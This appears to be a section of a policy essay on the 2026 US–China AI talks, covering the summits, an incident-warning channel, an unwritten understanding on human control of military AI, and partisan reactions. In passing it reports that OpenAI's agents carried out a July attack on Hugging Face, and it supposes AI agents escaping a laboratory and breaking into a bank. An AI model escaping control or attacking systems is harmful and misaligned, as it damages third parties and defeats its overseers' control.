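
The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the first Trump administration withdrew. The administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and America's NATO allies supported the charge. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned. Hawks also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty forbade the United States to have.

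## The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an unwritten understanding that people must be involved in military decisions. Neither government agreed to slow AI development, limit what its companies train or admit inspectors, so the agreements fall far short of the INF Treaty that Bernie Sanders wanted the two presidents to imitate. The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" for all AI.

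### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments gave different accounts of the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days after it came out, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two countries would start a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Trump had also mentioned AI guardrails to reporters, but the White House evidently didn't think the subject worth publicizing. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the outcome of the summit "a mutually useful ambiguity".

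Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks. Asia Times (2026) expected Xi's return visit to cover the risks of the most advanced models and intellectual property protection. It also reported Chinese commentators' view that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the visit, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

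Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs on the first day of talks. Late on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same terms the next day but called the technology "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence".

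On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected each side to tell the other how it tests its most powerful models before release and how it keeps people in charge. He said Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", which put him at odds with Steve Bannon. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) recorded.

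The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding was among the main achievements of the trip. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place.

### What the governments agreed

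The American and Chinese accounts match on the talks and the incident channel, but on little else.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Warnings of incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it | Not in Xinhua's reports of the summits |
| People in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi asked that AI "always remains under human control" |
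| Slowdown, training limits or inspections | None | None |

The incident channel is the most concrete result. It would be useful if something like the July attack on Hugging Face happened across the Pacific. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might reasonably blame the American government. A prompt warning could stop them from retaliating. China could also use the channel to warn the United States, and neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

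However, nobody has published the rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows about, and it relies heavily on what American companies choose to disclose.

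A more precise Cold War precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It limited no weapons, but the two countries signed the first SALT agreements eight months later. This is a fair example of a modest promise coming before a larger one, though the SALT negotiations were already well under way.

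Hawks can point to China's behaviour in past crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel is little use if one side stops answering when tension rises. Washington could find out whether China would answer by setting up the channel and testing it with minor alerts, and it would lose very little by trying.

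### The unwritten military understanding

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd 2026), also quoted him as saying that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

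These versions would permit different things. Requiring a person to be involved in every military decision would forbid drones that choose their own targets, but requiring it only for the launch of a major operation would allow an officer to order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose whom to kill. The difference has practical importance because on 30 September, five days after the White House published the terms of the dialogue, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

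According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only Xi's general remark about human control. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but Washington has no written text to cite to Beijing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations.

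### Trump on "globalist regulation"

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. This was milder than his position in September, when he had called the danger a hoax. Within a day or so, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

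Trump's statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to deals between two presidents, though he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made the same distinction in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". This position hurts the prospects of the technical agency in MIRI's draft treaty. It leaves more room for an agreement that the two governments enforce themselves, although Trump has not proposed one.

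Beijing's stated position is almost the reverse. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China is also building its own institution. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 29 countries that had signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai.

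Xi's call for human control of AI sounds more cooperative than Trump's position, but Beijing has not offered to limit its own companies. Its foreign ministry responded to the American laboratories' warnings in September by complaining of "fearmongering". Human Events' *Xi tells Trump US, China should 'strengthen cooperation' on AI* (2026) noted that China, like Trump, opposed a slowdown. Xi risks little by calling for human control as long as no American president asks what he would give up to achieve it.

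### How the right reacted

The documented reaction on the populist right was mild. Human Events, a conservative outlet whose best-known contributor is the activist Jack Posobiec, reported Xi's offer to cooperate on AI without attacking it. The Epoch Times was founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing persecutes, and is about as hostile to the Communist Party as any American newspaper. But its report on the military understanding mostly set out what Bessent and Trump had said.

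Bannon and congressional hawks had made their views on contact with China clear before the dialogue began. A week before Xi arrived, Bannon demanded an end to any exchange of AI knowledge with China, presumably including testing practices. Josh Hawley's decoupling bill could make the same exchange illegal, at least for the company researchers who know most about testing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had accused Beijing of violating American export controls.

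None of these positions is a reaction to the dialogue. Berkowitz, Frudd and VOA did not quote Bannon, Hawley or the committee in their reports on the agreements, which may only mean that the reporters didn't ask. A column in Blaze Media (2025), the conservative company that Glenn Beck founded, expresses distrust of Beijing but predates the 2026 summits. In it, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni described a scheme to smuggle about 400 advanced chips to China and expected the two presidents to dwell on cooperation while their countries headed for a collision over AI.

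Before the Beijing meeting, Harding and Smith (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in *The Trump–Xi Summit* that limited cooperation was acceptable if it served American interests without weakening US security or leverage. They wanted Trump to treat the summit as a "compliance checkpoint" to see whether China had kept its earlier promises. After the summit, the foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would be about managing tensions and limiting risks.

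The dialogue passes that test easily. It requires nothing from the United States except officials' time, and Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wanted talks "from a position of strength", also had little reason to complain. We therefore can't infer much from the mild reaction about how hawks would respond to an agreement that required US concessions. Their response to a proposal to let Chinese inspectors into Virginia would be much better evidence.

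### Why the talks began and why they stayed thin

Trade is the best explanation for how the talks began. Treasury Secretary Bessent's team discussed AI with the Chinese during trade consultations. Trump had practical reasons to keep relations warm, since a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Republicans had just lost ground in farm states in the midterm elections. In Shenzhen he asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm sales were easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

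The governments may also share a fear of accidents. China announced a dialogue in May, but the incident channel appeared only after the Hugging Face attack in July. Bessent has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, both of which worry AI safety advocates. But neither the advocates nor the laboratory chiefs can take credit for starting the talks, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did not call for a slower pace until September.

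Industry pressure helps explain what is missing. Jensen Huang attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, and Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests he was thinking of the stock market. But the industry was divided, and Trump had rejected two leading laboratories' request to slow down. He may not have needed much persuading, since he repeated in November that "whoever wins SI wins".

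Bessent made the same case on CNBC. He said the United States "must stay ahead" and that American frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also wrongly claimed that any AI attack comes from Chinese models; OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An official who believes the danger comes only from China has good reason to ask for warnings but no reason to offer limits.

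There is little direct evidence that hawks kept the talks from being more substantive. No report describes Trump dropping a stronger proposal because they objected, and he had twice overruled them on chip sales. They may have had an indirect effect, since Bessent and Kratsios both took care to say what the dialogue would not become, and an unwritten understanding gives critics no text to attack. Hawks probably influenced the talks more through the chip controls that Beijing resents than by shaping the agenda.

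China's own reluctance is harder to judge. A United Nations panel cited by Tanner and colleagues found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. A freeze at those levels would suit Washington better than Beijing, which may be why China prefers to negotiate at the United Nations, where it has more friends, than in a two-way deal where it would be the weaker side. Washington has not publicly proposed any limit, so both the hawks who are sure Beijing would refuse and the treaty supporters who think it might agree are guessing.

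### How much of the possible agenda the talks covered

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, offer a more modest standard than a treaty for judging the talks. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then graded how far the two countries agreed. For example, agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems, moderate on dangerous capabilities and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

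Based on this, they recommended topics and suggested who should discuss them. The table compares their list with what the two governments had announced by late November 2026.

| Topic | Who should discuss it | Progress in the 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Governments | Bessent expected an exchange of practices |
| Shared red lines for those capabilities | Governments | None announced |
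| Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals | Governments | Bessent named it as a possible later topic |
| Technical standards for product safety | Standards bodies | None announced |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Industry groups | None announced |
| Computing thresholds and registration of models | Unofficial experts | None announced |

The official talks had therefore begun to address one, and perhaps two, of the three topics meant for governments. The governments also went beyond the list in one respect, the incident channel. This is a poor result for six months of summits, but a reasonable one for a dialogue that may have barely met.

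Even the exchange on testing could be awkward, because the two countries test for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents call for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Chinese evaluators put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and pay more attention to politically sensitive material. American testing policy has also weakened since 2024. Trump rescinded the Biden order that underlies much of the American side of the comparison, and his June 2026 order asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release but lets them decline. American officials still have testing agreements with five leading developers, so they would have something to share.

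An exchange on testing could matter more than it sounds, because test results are one of the few things that could convince a government that racing ends in catastrophe. In the model of restraint and racing, a government that believes this holds back more readily. If Chinese and American testers found the same alarming behaviour in their own AI models, each government would have evidence that did not depend on trusting the other.

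Siddiqui and colleagues warn that overlap in the two governments' stated concerns doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. They looked for topics on which both governments had already expressed similar concerns at home, so their list favours uncontroversial ones. It omits inspections and a halt to training, and it leaves limits on computing power, the basis of MIRI's treaty, to unofficial experts.
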